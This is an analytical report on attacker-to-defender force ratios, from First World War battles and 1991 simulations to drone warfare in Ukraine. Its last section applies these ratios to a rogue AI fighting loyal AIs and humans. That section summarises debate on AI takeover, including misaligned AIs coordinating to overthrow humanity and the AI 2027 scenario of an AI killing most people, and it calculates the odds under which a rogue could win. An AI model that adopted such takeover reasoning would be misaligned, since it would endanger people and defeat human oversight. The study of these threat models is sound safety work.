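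The first was Operation Michael, the German offensive against the British on the Somme in March 1918. The Germans broke through and advanced about 65 kilometres in two weeks, although they had few tanks and a limited numerical advantage, roughly 1.1:1 in divisions across the whole Western Front. Theories based on technology predict that defenders should have held in the age of the machine gun, and theories based on numbers predict little success from so small a superiority.

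Biddle attributes the outcome to the Germans' modern way of attacking and to British defences that were too shallow to stop them. ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), an essay on a history blog, describes some of the German methods. A short bombardment left the ground less broken up than a long one would have, and assault troops followed closely behind a moving curtain of shells. Their instructors told them to run towards the explosions, because the guns kept shifting their fire forward and should not hit the same place twice.

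The Germans had also massed their troops against the British sector, and there was fog on the first morning. Biddle considered both explanations, but mass alone is a weak one, because Allied attackers who outnumbered the defenders by more than three to one had failed against German trenches at Loos and elsewhere. Fog would have reduced the attackers' exposure whatever tactics they used, so it is harder to separate from Biddle's own explanation.

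ACOUP denies that infiltration tactics broke the trench stalemate, and notes that the Germans were not the only army to use them. Its disagreement with Biddle is partly about what breaking the stalemate means. Biddle explains why the Germans got through the line, but he accepts that they failed to turn their breakthrough into a decisive victory.

Operation Goodwood, the British attack east of Caen in July 1944, was the opposite case. The British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans. According to HistoryNet, more than 4,500 Allied aircraft took part on the first day and dropped about 7,700 tons of bombs, nearly half of them in under 45 minutes. An analyst judging by either numbers or weapons would have expected the attack to succeed, but it stopped after gaining about ten kilometres. War History Online's *Operation Goodwood* puts the Allied losses at 5,537 men and 400 tanks, a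 third of the British armour in France.

The military history website Weapons and Warfare quotes a British general, Scotter, who had looked for a precedent for NATO's defence of Germany. He described Goodwood as a weak German regimental group holding three armoured divisions on an eight-mile front. That is a force ratio of 9:1 if a regimental group is about a third of a division, but the ratio is misleading because the Germans had much of their strength in reserve behind the front. Keeping it there helped the defence work. Biddle attributes the result to the depth and concealment of the German positions, and to British tanks advancing on a narrow front without enough support from other arms.

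Some historians argue that General Montgomery never meant to break out and wanted mainly to keep German armour away from the Americans, who broke out farther west a week later. If so, the small gain in ground is less surprising. The tank losses still need explaining, since an attacker with this much superiority would be unlikely to choose to lose so many.

### Why did so few Coalition soldiers die in 1991?

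Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, is a different kind of test. Theories of numbers and of technology both predict that the Coalition would win, so the question is why it lost so few troops. Of 795,000 Coalition troops, 240 died, fewer than one in 3,000. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), this was less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in 1967. Most published forecasts of losses had been more than ten times too high.

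The Coalition had many more troops than Iraq in the theatre, but not in many of the important battles, so numbers do not explain its low losses. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Republican Guard brigade of about the same size, which was in prepared positions on a front of less than ten kilometres. The Americans destroyed it without losing a soldier. At 73 Easting, American cavalry with 68 armoured vehicles attacked a larger Iraqi force and destroyed 113 of its armoured vehicles. The attackers' force ratio was about 0.6:1 even if only the destroyed Iraqi vehicles are counted. The Americans lost one vehicle and one soldier to Iraqi fire.

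About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the air attacks. Many conscripts at the border gave up, but the Republican Guard fought. At 73 Easting, American crews heard small-arms fire hitting their vehicles, and some Iraqi infantry hid until the Americans had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind. The Iraqis also counterattacked after dark. Biddle estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks resisted, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

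Better American tanks cannot be the whole explanation either. The Marines, in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, units with the newest tanks usually lost mock battles against a skilled opponent with simulated Soviet T-72s, the Republican Guard's type of tank. This comparison suggests that much depended on the skill of the T-72 crews, although mock battles differ from real ones.

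The Iraqis at 73 Easting made elementary mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles were the only landmarks in a flat desert, so the Americans could see where to aim. American shells passed through the sand. The Iraqis laid hardly any mines and could not direct their artillery at moving targets. Their outposts gave no warning, so many crews were outside their vehicles. Some mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters.

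Biddle concluded that the Coalition's technology and skill multiplied the damage from these mistakes. Thermal sights help most against an enemy who is visible, and surprise does more harm to an army whose crews have learned to stay out of their tanks because of air attacks.

### 73 Easting fought again with better Iraqi tactics

The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, and the US Army had recorded the battle of 73 Easting almost minute by minute and rebuilt it in a computer simulation called Janus. Biddle reran the battle in Janus, changing the tactics and equipment one at a time. The table shows how many vehicles the Americans lost in each version. Good positions are dug below ground level, and a tank moves up from them to fire only when its own crew sees a target.

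| Version | Iraqi positions | Iraqi outposts gave warning | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | Poor | No | All | 2 |
| A | Good | Yes | All | 48 |
| B | Good | No | All | 5 |
| C | Poor | Yes | All | 2 |
| D | Poor | Yes | No thermal sights | 39 |
| E | Poor | No | No thermal sights | 16 |
| F | Poor | No | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
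| G | Poor | No | All, but attackers strung out | More than 25 |

With only the Iraqi positions corrected, the Americans lost three more vehicles, and with only a warning provided, they lost no more. With both corrected, they lost 46 more, which brought their losses to over 70% of their force, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. The combined effect was therefore much larger than the sum of the separate effects, because the Americans could use their technology to exploit either mistake on its own.

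Lanchester's square law converts these results into break-even force ratios, assuming that the 86 vehicles were the whole Iraqi force. In the actual battle, the defenders' kill rate was only about 4% of the attackers', so the Americans could have been outnumbered five to one without losing a larger share of their force than the Iraqis. In version A, the kill rates were about equal and the break-even ratio was 1:1. Better positions and a radio message therefore had the same effect as a fivefold increase in Iraqi numbers. By comparison, the study of fortifications by Dupuy's company found that digging in multiplied strength by only about 1.3.

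The square law may be a poor description of tank battles in a sandstorm, so these figures are rough. The match in the first row is also not independent evidence that Janus is right, because one stated purpose of the Institute for Defense Analyses (1992) work was to find out what changes would make the simulation match reality. Even so, the match was inexact, with the simulated Iraqis losing 86 vehicles and the real ones 113. Comparing the versions is more useful than looking at any single row, but it still depends on Janus handling concealment and surprise correctly in battles that never took place.

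Daryl Press, a political scientist, argued that the Gulf War result was overdetermined, meaning that the Coalition had more advantages than it needed to win with so few losses. Biddle answered him and other critics in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). The Janus simulation counts against Press's argument, at least for this battle. American losses rose more than tenfold when the Iraqis stopped making the two mistakes, when the Americans lost both technical advantages, and when the Americans arrived in a badly spread-out formation. But anyone who distrusts Janus will not be persuaded.

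### What the statistics can and cannot test

No large set of battle records shows whether each army used the modern system, so Biddle had to test his theory indirectly, using three datasets. The Correlates of War project records the wars of the past two centuries with the populations, armies and military spending of the countries involved. CDB90 is the Army's version of Dupuy's battle records, and MILTECH measures how advanced each side's weapons were.

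The usual measures of national strength predicted the winner about as well as a coin toss. This agrees with the weak effect of force ratios in the Army's battle records, though the selection effect could produce the same result even if numbers mattered a lot.

Biddle's other tests compared the theories' predictions about losses, ground gained and duration. If weapons alone set the balance between attack and defence, average results should shift as weapons change. If he is right, results should instead vary more over time, with exposed armies doing worse and worse while well-hidden ones do about as well as before. He therefore tested whether the variation had grown. He also used an army's nationality as a stand-in for how well it fought, and estimated how the chance of a battle ending changed from day to day.

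The data contradicted the rival theories on most of the predictions Biddle could test, and mostly or fully supported his own theory on most of its predictions. This tally shows the direction of the effects but not their size, so a commander could not use it to work out how many extra soldiers the modern system is worth. His stand-in measures are also weak. Nationality reflects a country's wealth, equipment and morale as well as its tactics, and results would also vary more if later wars were simply fought between more unequal armies.

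Rotte and Schmidt (2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 in *On the Production of Victory*, and their results also conflict with the emphasis on technology, which supports half of Biddle's argument. Testing the other half, that tactics decide whether numbers matter, requires records of what the soldiers on both sides did.

### Georgia in 2008

*Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* is useful because it applies Biddle's equations unchanged to a war between Russia and Georgia that took place after he had published them. The Russians had more troops and the Georgians, by the model's measure, had slightly more modern equipment. The Georgians had no prepared defences when they met the Russians, so the author assumed that half of the Georgians' forward troops were exposed, which is Biddle's standard value for an army that does not use the modern system.

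The Russian attack broke through, although according to the model it should have failed. On 8 August the Russians moved about 60 kilometres from the tunnel at the border to the edge of Tskhinvali, the capital of South Ossetia, and on 11 August they attacked over about 20 kilometres. Even the slower of these advances was far above the model's maximum speed for a breakthrough, because attacking that fast should have exposed the Russians to too much fire.

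The author chose a speed for the Georgian reserves that made the model more likely to predict a breakthrough. One Georgian brigade had covered 150 kilometres in 18 hours, and he applied that speed, 200 kilometres a day, to all the reserves. They would have been slower in combat, and slower reserves make a breakthrough less likely in the model. Even so, the model would have predicted the breakthrough only if the Georgians had been 95% exposed.

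*Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* argues that Biddle's model failed in Georgia because the shock of the attack broke the Georgians' morale and cohesion. The model has no variable for this effect. It can calculate how many defenders the attackers will hit and when reinforcements will arrive, but not whether the defenders will stay to fight. Attackers face much less danger moving fast along a road if the defenders have stopped shooting. The author also notes that the model has the most difficulty predicting wars in which neither army uses the modern system, particularly when neither has an overwhelming advantage in numbers or technology. Its failure in Georgia therefore may not mean that it would fail for armies that do use the modern system.

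### Can anyone measure force employment before the battle?

An analyst who decides that an army used good tactics because it won has not explained why it won. Dupuy's quality factor had the same problem. Biddle responds by examining specific actions instead of grading overall skill. For example, a reconnaissance aircraft could in principle have photographed the sand piles at 73 Easting before the battle, and an analyst could have marked them as a mistake without knowing who would win.

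Some parts of the modern system, such as depth, reserves and the quality of trenches, can be observed before a battle. Whether lieutenants will use their initiative under fire cannot, and peacetime exercises are only a rough guide to it. After a battle, someone choosing among dozens of features can usually find one that the loser handled badly. The Dupuy Institute reports that Biddle thought past predictions based on force employment had a poor record. His theory explains some of those failures, but a better record would require forecasts made before the fighting.

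Owens's main criticism is that armies with better tactics have often lost wars. Most military historians think the German army fought better than its opponents in both world wars but lost both because of Allied resources and German strategic mistakes. This limits Biddle's theory more than it refutes it, because he set out to explain operations rather than wars, and he says military power does not guarantee victory. But it does mean the larger side can still win the war through numbers if it can survive losing battles while it learns.

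The theory also covers only medium- and high-intensity land warfare over territory, not guerrilla wars, war at sea or the bombing of cities. Biddle acknowledged that a technology able to find and destroy any target regardless of cover would overturn the modern system, but he did not expect one soon. He has since applied the argument to the use of drones in Ukraine.

In Biddle's theory, the value of force employment, numbers or technology depends on the other two, so the same thousand extra soldiers might win one battle and only add to the casualties in another. A planner therefore can't just add up each side's advantages. In a 2005 review, Richard Kugler summarized the thesis as force employment playing as big a role as numbers and technology, which is easier to accept but omits this dependence.

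### Is there a constant advantage to defending?

Political scientists often describe whole periods as favouring attack or defence, and use this offence-defence balance to explain alliances and wars, including the outbreak of the First World War. Biddle (2001) took up this idea in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, three years before the book. If his account is right, the machine gun did not give every defender in 1918 the same advantage, and the tank did not remove that advantage from every defender in 1944. The British on the Somme and the Germans near Caen got very different results from defending, each the opposite of what one would expect from the weapons of the time.

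A single break-even ratio for all armies would therefore be an average of very different cases. In the simulation of 73 Easting, the same attackers on the same ground had a break-even ratio of about 0.2:1 or 1:1, depending on two things the defenders did. Both figures are well below 3:1, partly because the attackers were skilled and well equipped.

Biddle's theory allows for a steadier ratio between armies that both use the modern system, since he found that results between them changed little as weapons improved. Mearsheimer had likewise limited the three-to-one rule to troops of about equal ability. But two capable armies can still differ in how deep their defences are and how many troops they keep in reserve, and neither Biddle's cases nor his statistics give a number for the defender's advantage between them. The closest evidence in the battle records comes from the fighting in France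 and Germany in 1944, where attackers usually beat defenders of similar competence with much less than a three-to-one advantage.

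## Have drones changed how many attackers are needed?

Drones have made it much harder for attackers in Ukraine to gather a superior force and bring it to the front intact, but the war has not produced a new force ratio to replace three to one. In the first half of 2026, Russian soldiers often advanced in groups of six or fewer, and Russia's main offensives took 11 to 20 days to gain a kilometre. Either attackers now need far more than three to one, or the number of soldiers no longer measures an army's strength well enough for any ratio to be useful.

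### Three attacks from 2022 and 2023

These three attacks took place before drones did most of the killing.

| Attack | Estimated local force ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian advance on Kyiv, early 2022 | 12:1 | Failed |
| Ukrainian offensive at Kharkiv, September 2022 | 8:1 | Breakthrough, at 7,400 metres a day |
| Ukrainian offensive in the south, June to October 2023 | 1.5:1 planned, about 1:1 or less in practice | Failed, at 90 metres a day |

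The 12:1 ratio for Kyiv comes from *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. It describes only the start of the battle, before Ukraine mobilised. Russia had misled Ukraine into keeping most of its troops away from the capital. But Russia had kept the plan so secret that its own units were not ready to carry it out, and it had no other plan when the quick advance failed. Across the whole country, Russia had only about twice as many guns and rocket launchers as Ukraine, and Ukraine still matched its artillery for the first six weeks. RUSI credits the massed fire of two Ukrainian artillery brigades with stopping the advance on Kyiv.

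The ratio for Kharkiv is weaker evidence. According to the Long War Journal (2022), it came from the top Russian-installed official in the region, who had reason to exaggerate it. Russia had left its lines there thin to reinforce Kherson, where Ukraine had advertised an attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How the Battle for the Donbas Shaped Ukraine’s Success* (2022) adds that Russia's heavy losses in the spring and early summer had made the breakthrough possible.

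Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024), in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, describe the plan for the southern offensive. Ukraine would use 12 brigades, three of them to pin down Russian troops farther east. The other nine would face six Russian regiments on a 30-kilometre front, a ratio of 1.5:1 if a brigade equals a regiment. The planners considered this favourable if the attack broke through within seven days. But new brigades with little training and too few mine-clearing vehicles attacked where the Russians expected them. The attack slowed, and Russia could use all 105,000 of its troops in the area instead of the 30% that Ukraine had planned to face.

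By the three-to-one rule, Ukraine would have needed about 95,000 soldiers to beat that 30%, but 315,000 to beat the whole force. It had about 400,000 combat troops in the entire country. Reinforcements have the same effect in Davis's calculation, on a smaller scale.

Watling and colleagues doubt that extra assault companies would have added much, because there was too little room to use them. Ukrainian armoured companies drove in single file along narrow lanes through the minefields. When the Russians hit the leading vehicle, those behind could not turn round without setting off mines, and Russian artillery then destroyed them. In one later attack, 15 Ukrainians drove 88 Russians out of a position.

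Watling and colleagues blame the failure mainly on planning, preparation and the lack of surprise. *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, attributes the slow advance to the Ukrainians' switch to small-unit tactics, their lack of aircraft and the Russian fortifications, not to poor strategic choices. Drones appear in both accounts, but not as the main cause.

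All these ratios are rough. Watling and colleagues worked with the Ukrainian General Staff and state that their analysis is not impartial. Lawrence knows of no reliable troop numbers for either side, but he guesses that in three of five successful offensives between 2022 and 2024, the attacker had nothing close to a 3:1 advantage.

### Why attackers now move in small groups

A commander who wants a 3:1 advantage at one point has to gather troops there, and drones watch the roads and fields they must cross. Lawrence notes that the defender now often sees troops concentrating and can respond promptly. The attacker then loses the head start over the defender's reserves that makes it possible to attack with a low overall force ratio. Drone crews may also react faster than any reserve, since a crew whose drones can fly 20 kilometres can strike in a neighbouring sector without moving.

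CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a July 2026 study with data to the end of June, has the newest detailed figures. It describes a "kill zone" of about 20 to 40 kilometres where movement is difficult, and cites estimates that drones cause over 90% of Russian casualties.

The depth of this zone matters because losses accumulate as attackers cross it. Suppose the defender's fire hits a tenth of the remaining attackers in each kilometre. Out of 100 attackers, 90 arrive if only the last kilometre is dangerous, but only about 35 arrive if the last ten are. In the second case, a force that set out with a 3:1 advantage reaches the defenders at roughly 1:1.

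Russian troops try to avoid this by slipping between Ukrainian positions a few at a time. Drones still find many of them, and those who get through are usually too few to do more than hold a small pocket of ground. Kofman and Evans (2026) judge in *Update from the Battlefield* that these infiltration tactics have failed to produce meaningful gains.

The defenders have spread out too. The headline of Hvylya's *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*, a spring 2026 interview with the military analyst Michael Kofman, suggests how thin the line has become. Against 15 defenders, an attacker needs only 45 soldiers for a 3:1 advantage over a whole kilometre of front. Russia can find 45 soldiers almost anywhere, but it has trouble getting them there alive and then sending enough others to exploit a gap.

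### Rates of advance and losses from 2024 to 2026

CSIS measures how far the front moved in a straight line during the most prominent offensives:

| Offensive | Period | Distance | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, Avdiivka to Pokrovsk | February 2024 to January 2026 | 50 km | 70 m |
| Russian, towards Kostiantynivka | August 2025 to June 2026 | 16 km | 50 m |
| Russian, towards Sloviansk | December 2025 to June 2026 | 15 km | 90 m |
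| Ukrainian, around Oleksandrivka | January to June 2026 | 12 km | 90 m |

These distances are easier to check than casualties, but the averages depend on which offensives and dates CSIS chose. Russia's main offensives since 2024 advanced 15 to 70 metres a day, according to an earlier CSIS study quoted by The Cipher Brief. In April and May 2026 Russia lost about 400 square kilometres more than it captured.

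The slow pace alone does not show what effect drones have had. Ukraine's 2023 offensive also averaged 90 metres a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Defence Matters, and CSIS compares the latest rates to those of the Battle of the Somme in 1916. But defenders may now need far fewer soldiers to hold an attacker to that pace. In 2023 Russia had about 3,500 troops per kilometre of the southern sector, counting reserves and artillery crews. The difference between that and the 15 per kilometre is enormous, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the 15 presumably counts only soldiers in forward positions.

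The exchange ratio is much less certain. CSIS estimates that Russia lost two to three soldiers (killed, wounded or missing) for each Ukrainian during much of the war, and nearly eight in the first half of 2026. It puts Russian losses in 2026 at 30,000 to 34,000 a month, so a ratio of 8:1 would mean that Ukraine lost about 4,000 a month. CSIS's totals imply that Ukraine lost an average of 11,000 to 13,000 a month before 2026. Most of the change in the ratio would therefore come from Ukrainian losses falling by about two-thirds. That is possible if Ukraine now keeps fewer soldiers near the front and uses more drones, but CSIS gives no separate estimate of Ukraine's losses in 2026.

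In an interview cited in the Wall Street Journal's *Ukraine’s New Air Power Paradigm*, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, gave the same ratio, up from three to one in December. This is weak confirmation because he and CSIS may have relied on the same estimates. CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* warns that casualty figures are imprecise and that governments have political reasons to inflate or shrink them. The ratio also covers all losses on both sides, including those from Ukraine's own attacks, so it only approximates the number of attackers lost for each defender.

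Exchange ratios were also high earlier in this war. In the battle for Bakhmut, which ended in 2023, the Wagner mercenary group had 19,547 fighters killed and a similar number seriously wounded, while about 10,000 Ukrainians were killed or severely wounded, a ratio of about 4:1. That ratio gives every casualty equal weight, but 88% of Wagner's losses were convicts with little training, and many of the Ukrainians were experienced soldiers whom Ukraine then lacked for its summer offensive. Watling and colleagues think Ukraine should have withdrawn earlier.

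### Is this a new kind of defence?

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the changes in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural shift in how armies fight. Erik Davis (2025), who is not the Davis of the RAND studies, argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones create a "mass effect" that challenges the principle of concentrating forces. An army used to need many soldiers or guns in one place to produce heavy fire there. With enough cheap, accurate drones, it can produce that fire while its soldiers stay dispersed.

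Biddle thinks the tools used in Ukraine are often new but have mostly produced familiar results. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn’t revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he points out that Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half their initial tanks in a year and a half, while Germany lost 113% of its initial tanks in 1943 alone. He also estimates that Ukrainian artillery caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He regards this as a steady increase of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year, which would give around seven by 2023.

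His figure of eight depends on the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of Russian casualties and on an assumption that artillery caused 85% of them. It is also out of date. If drones now cause over 90% of Russian casualties, the number of casualties per shell no longer measures how dangerous the battlefield is.

Biddle's explanation of the earlier offensives has held up better. He argues in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* that a breakthrough has long required defenders who are badly positioned, unprepared, short of supplies or unwilling to fight. The Russians at Kharkiv in 2022 fit this description, but by late spring 2023 they had deep, prepared defences in the south. This difference is enough to explain the contrast between the two offensives, without a revolution in warfare.

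He also expects armies to adapt to new weapons, and in some cases they have. Ukraine's guided Excalibur shells were about 70% effective early in the war, but by August 2023, because of Russian jamming, they hit their aim point 6% of the time. Weapons are also adapted in response. Ukraine's $6,000 Hornet drone recognises targets with its own software and needs no satellite link, so jamming the link does not stop it.

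Factors besides drones have held Russia back. CSIS lists poor training, low morale, weak coordination between combat arms, and the loss of access to Starlink satellite communications in early 2026. Kofman adds that Russia has been unable to build substantial reserves. A better army might suppress the defender's drone crews before advancing, and Russia's Rubikon drone unit has had some success in striking Ukrainian operators and supply lines.

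Drones seem to have made massed attacks ruinous for these two armies, a larger change than Biddle allowed for in 2023. The change still fits his general theory fairly well, because in that theory the value of numbers depends on how exposed the soldiers are. Some Russian infiltrators still get through, so cover and concealment still work, though they now protect half a dozen soldiers better than they protect a battalion.

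### What should a planner count?

Reynolds and Watling (2026), in *Measuring Lethality*, a RUSI paper from April, consider how the British Army could prepare to fight a larger Russian force. They find very little operational data to support the three-to-one rule, though they accept that experienced commanders find it handy for quick judgements. They also warn against replacing it with another single number, because a total can hide the one shortage that makes an army useless. They propose four measures instead:

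| Measure | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Overmatch | How many of an army's weapons can defeat or seriously threaten their intended targets | A main battle tank against a light armoured vehicle |
| Potential | How many targets a unit could destroy in one action | A helicopter with eight missiles, each with a 75% chance of a kill, could destroy six |
| Endurance | How long a unit can keep fighting before it needs replacing | A brigade that must stop one regiment after another |
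| Efficiency | How much damage an army gets for the cost of its weapons | 45 to 60 drones, at about $1,500 each, to knock out a tank |

By these measures, two groups with the same number of soldiers can have very different strengths. Suppose a crew of four has 100 drones. The crew causes 20 deaths if 20% of the drones each kill one person, but only eight if jamming or poor training lowers the rate to 8%. Once the drones run out, the crew is no stronger than four soldiers without drones.

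Drones also do not simply replace other weapons. A drone crew can spend hours knocking out a tank, while one soldier with an anti-tank missile could do it in about 30 seconds. Reynolds and Watling also describe a Ukrainian strike on three well-defended targets. They estimate that Ukraine would have needed 60 guided rockets to be sure of destroying the targets, because Russian air defences would have stopped most of them. Ukraine instead sent 118 cheap drones to suppress the air defences, and then needed only 18 rockets. At the prices they give, the drones and rockets together cost about a third as much as 60 rockets would have.

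A ratio of soldiers also leaves out the contribution of robots and data. According to the Hoover Institution, Ukrainian ground robots carried out thousands of missions a month in mid-2026, and units increasingly used them to take and hold ground. In *Ukraine’s Drone War*, Kasapoglu writes that Ukraine cannot match Russia in a classic force ratio but can generate combat power from robots and data.

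One can still use the casualty estimates to calculate a break-even force ratio, at which both sides lose the same fraction of their forces. Lawrence guessed in 2024 that the two armies were close to equal in size. If they still are, Lanchester's square law gives a break-even ratio of about 2.8:1 (the square root of eight) for an exchange ratio of 8:1, and between 1.4:1 and 1.7:1 for the earlier exchange ratios of 2:1 to 3:1. The 2.8:1 result is close to three to one, but it does not establish that drones have made the three-to-one rule true.

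But under the linear law, the same 8:1 gives a break-even force ratio of 8:1, and nobody has shown that either law describes this war. Both calculations also assume that a side's killing power depends on its number of soldiers, when much of Ukraine's depends on its supply of drones. A shortage of drones or a better jammer could change the break-even ratio within weeks, even if troop numbers stayed the same.

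The number of soldiers still affects how long each side can keep fighting. CSIS estimates that in 2026 Russia lost 3,000 to 7,000 more soldiers a month than it recruited. This monthly shortfall is about 1% of the force Russia had in Ukraine in 2023, and some of the wounded will return, so a shortage of men would weaken Russia only gradually.

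## How outnumbered could a rogue AI be under these numbers?

A rogue AI here means an AI system, or a group of copies of one, that acts against the people and other AI systems around it. If the estimates from land warfare applied to AI systems, a rogue AI that was no better than the defenders would need between 1.3 and 3 times their combined strength to break even. It could win while outnumbered only if it was much more capable than each defender, or if it could beat the defenders one group at a time.

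The size of this disadvantage matters because several people have argued that having many AI systems of similar ability would keep humanity fairly safe. They argue that most of the systems would help stop any that went wrong, and that the rogue would lose.

### Who thinks the loyal systems would win?

When Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked them whether sharing its work would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors", much as humanity collectively restrains bad people. He worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes this exchange and disagrees with Altman.

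Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument to TIME in January 2024. He expected "smarter, good AIs" to take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people. His interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun answered that plenty of Americans already own powerful weapons. He assumed the good systems would be better as well as more numerous, because he thought open research would keep their owners ahead.

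The fullest version is in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons, then hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this story while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

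Buterin puts rough numbers on one such defence, against airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut the spread fourfold, immediate warning of infection threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. This figure is far larger than any advantage Dupuy gave to a defender, but it measures the spread of a disease, so it can't be used in a force ratio. Buterin also argues that the defence needn't be perfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

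He is optimistic only if local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control run physical security, Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and it does not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. He calls defence "unrealistic precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described the worst case as a sudden leap, perhaps in nanotechnology or algorithms, that could let whoever made it find all the other improvements first and take over.

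*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a reason why AI systems might help stop a rogue even if they had no loyalty to people. It proposes A-corps, legal entities through which AI agents could own assets and which the law could dissolve if they misbehaved. Agents that profit from trade and a stable legal order would have their own reasons to stop a rogue from destroying it. Self-interest is a weaker requirement than loyalty, but it works only while the agents expect to do better under the existing order than under the rogue's.

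### What do the critics reject?

Some critics doubt that the other AI systems would be on humanity's side. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky thinks a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but not to those in which AI systems have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate. "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans," he writes.

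Karnofsky's argument holds even if the AI systems are no cleverer than people. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. Working-age people worldwide would still outnumber the copies by ten to twenty to one, but the copies could earn money, buy more hardware and increase their number to billions.

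In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied to Buterin that in the scenario's bad ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the second-strongest AI is no help. In the discussion below the post, Lukas Finnveden expected that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Abram Demski added that even hundreds of AI companies might not produce independent defenders, because they would all use similar training methods and data.

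The commenter GideonF was less sure that such AIs would stay together. If three of them split all future resources equally, each would get a third, but one might do better by helping humanity defeat the other two in return for, say, 80%. Thane Ruthenis answered that people would have no way to enforce the bargain once the AI no longer needed them.

Another group of objections concerns the loyal AIs' ability. Kokotajlo fears that loyal AIs six months behind the rogue would lose, and would be less worried if several companies were within three months of the frontier. But he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag was tolerable because an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

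Alexander objected in 2015 that progress might be too sudden for close rivals to exist. He imagined a scale of intelligence on which modern humans score 100 and *Homo erectus* 99.9, and described the difference as that between being "frequently eaten by lions" and having to pass laws to protect lions from people. If AI improved slowly, he expected many systems of roughly equal ability, and he thought OpenAI's plan made most sense in that case. He also thought a government would probably act once it noticed that someone had become a quarter as powerful as itself. A rogue AI that grew slowly would therefore have to fight while its opponent was still four times as powerful.

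Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked whether anyone would build the defences in time. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. His example is a fair warning that people don't always build a defence when the technology for it exists, although one missing product is weak evidence of what they would do in an emergency.

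### One fight against everyone

None of these writers calculates how outnumbered a rogue AI could be and still win, so the calculation below is this report's own. It treats AI systems as if they were soldiers, and applies Lanchester's equations and the estimates of the defender's advantage from land warfare to them. A system's kill rate is the number of opposing systems it can put out of action per unit of time, by whatever means. Treating AI systems this way is a large assumption, since even land battles often don't follow the equations.

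Let m be the defender's strength multiplier. Dupuy's values for m are 1.3 for a hasty defence, 1.5 for a prepared one and 2.4 for fortifications on rugged ground. The three-to-one rule implies 3. Break-even here means a fight that destroys both sides.

If the defenders outnumber the rogue ten to one and m is 1.5, they fight as if they outnumbered it fifteen to one. Each rogue system must therefore be worth fifteen defending systems that have no advantage of position. This strength edge requires a different kill rate under each law, because the square law counts numbers twice:

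| Defender's multiplier | Strength edge needed at 10 to 1 | Kill-rate edge, square law | Kill-rate edge, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 13 | 169 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 225 | 15 |
| 2.4 | 24 | 576 | 24 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 | 30 |

The choice of law matters more than the defender's multiplier. Without an advantage for the defender, a force outnumbered ten to one would need a kill-rate edge of 100 under the square law and 10 under the linear law. MacKay's mixed equations fall somewhere between, since in the earlier example such a force was on its way to winning with an edge of 50.

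A kill-rate edge of 225 would be extraordinary between two human armies, but may not be for a very advanced AI fighting people. Buterin refers to AI 2027's superintelligent copies "thinking at 2400x human speed". If thinking 2,400 times as fast multiplied the kill rate by 2,400, the copies' strength edge under the square law would be about 49. With m at 1.5, they could break even when outnumbered 33 to one. Raising m from 1.3 to 3 would lower the break-even ratio from 38 to one to 16 to one, so the defender's advantage would matter, but much less than the difference in speed. Under the linear law, with m at 1.5, the copies could break even when outnumbered 1,600 to one.

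Those figures probably greatly overstate the copies' strength. Thinking faster does not make a factory build drones faster, which is roughly Davidson's point about infrastructure. The figures also compare AI with people, whereas Buterin's argument is about an AI that faces other AIs nearly as good as itself.

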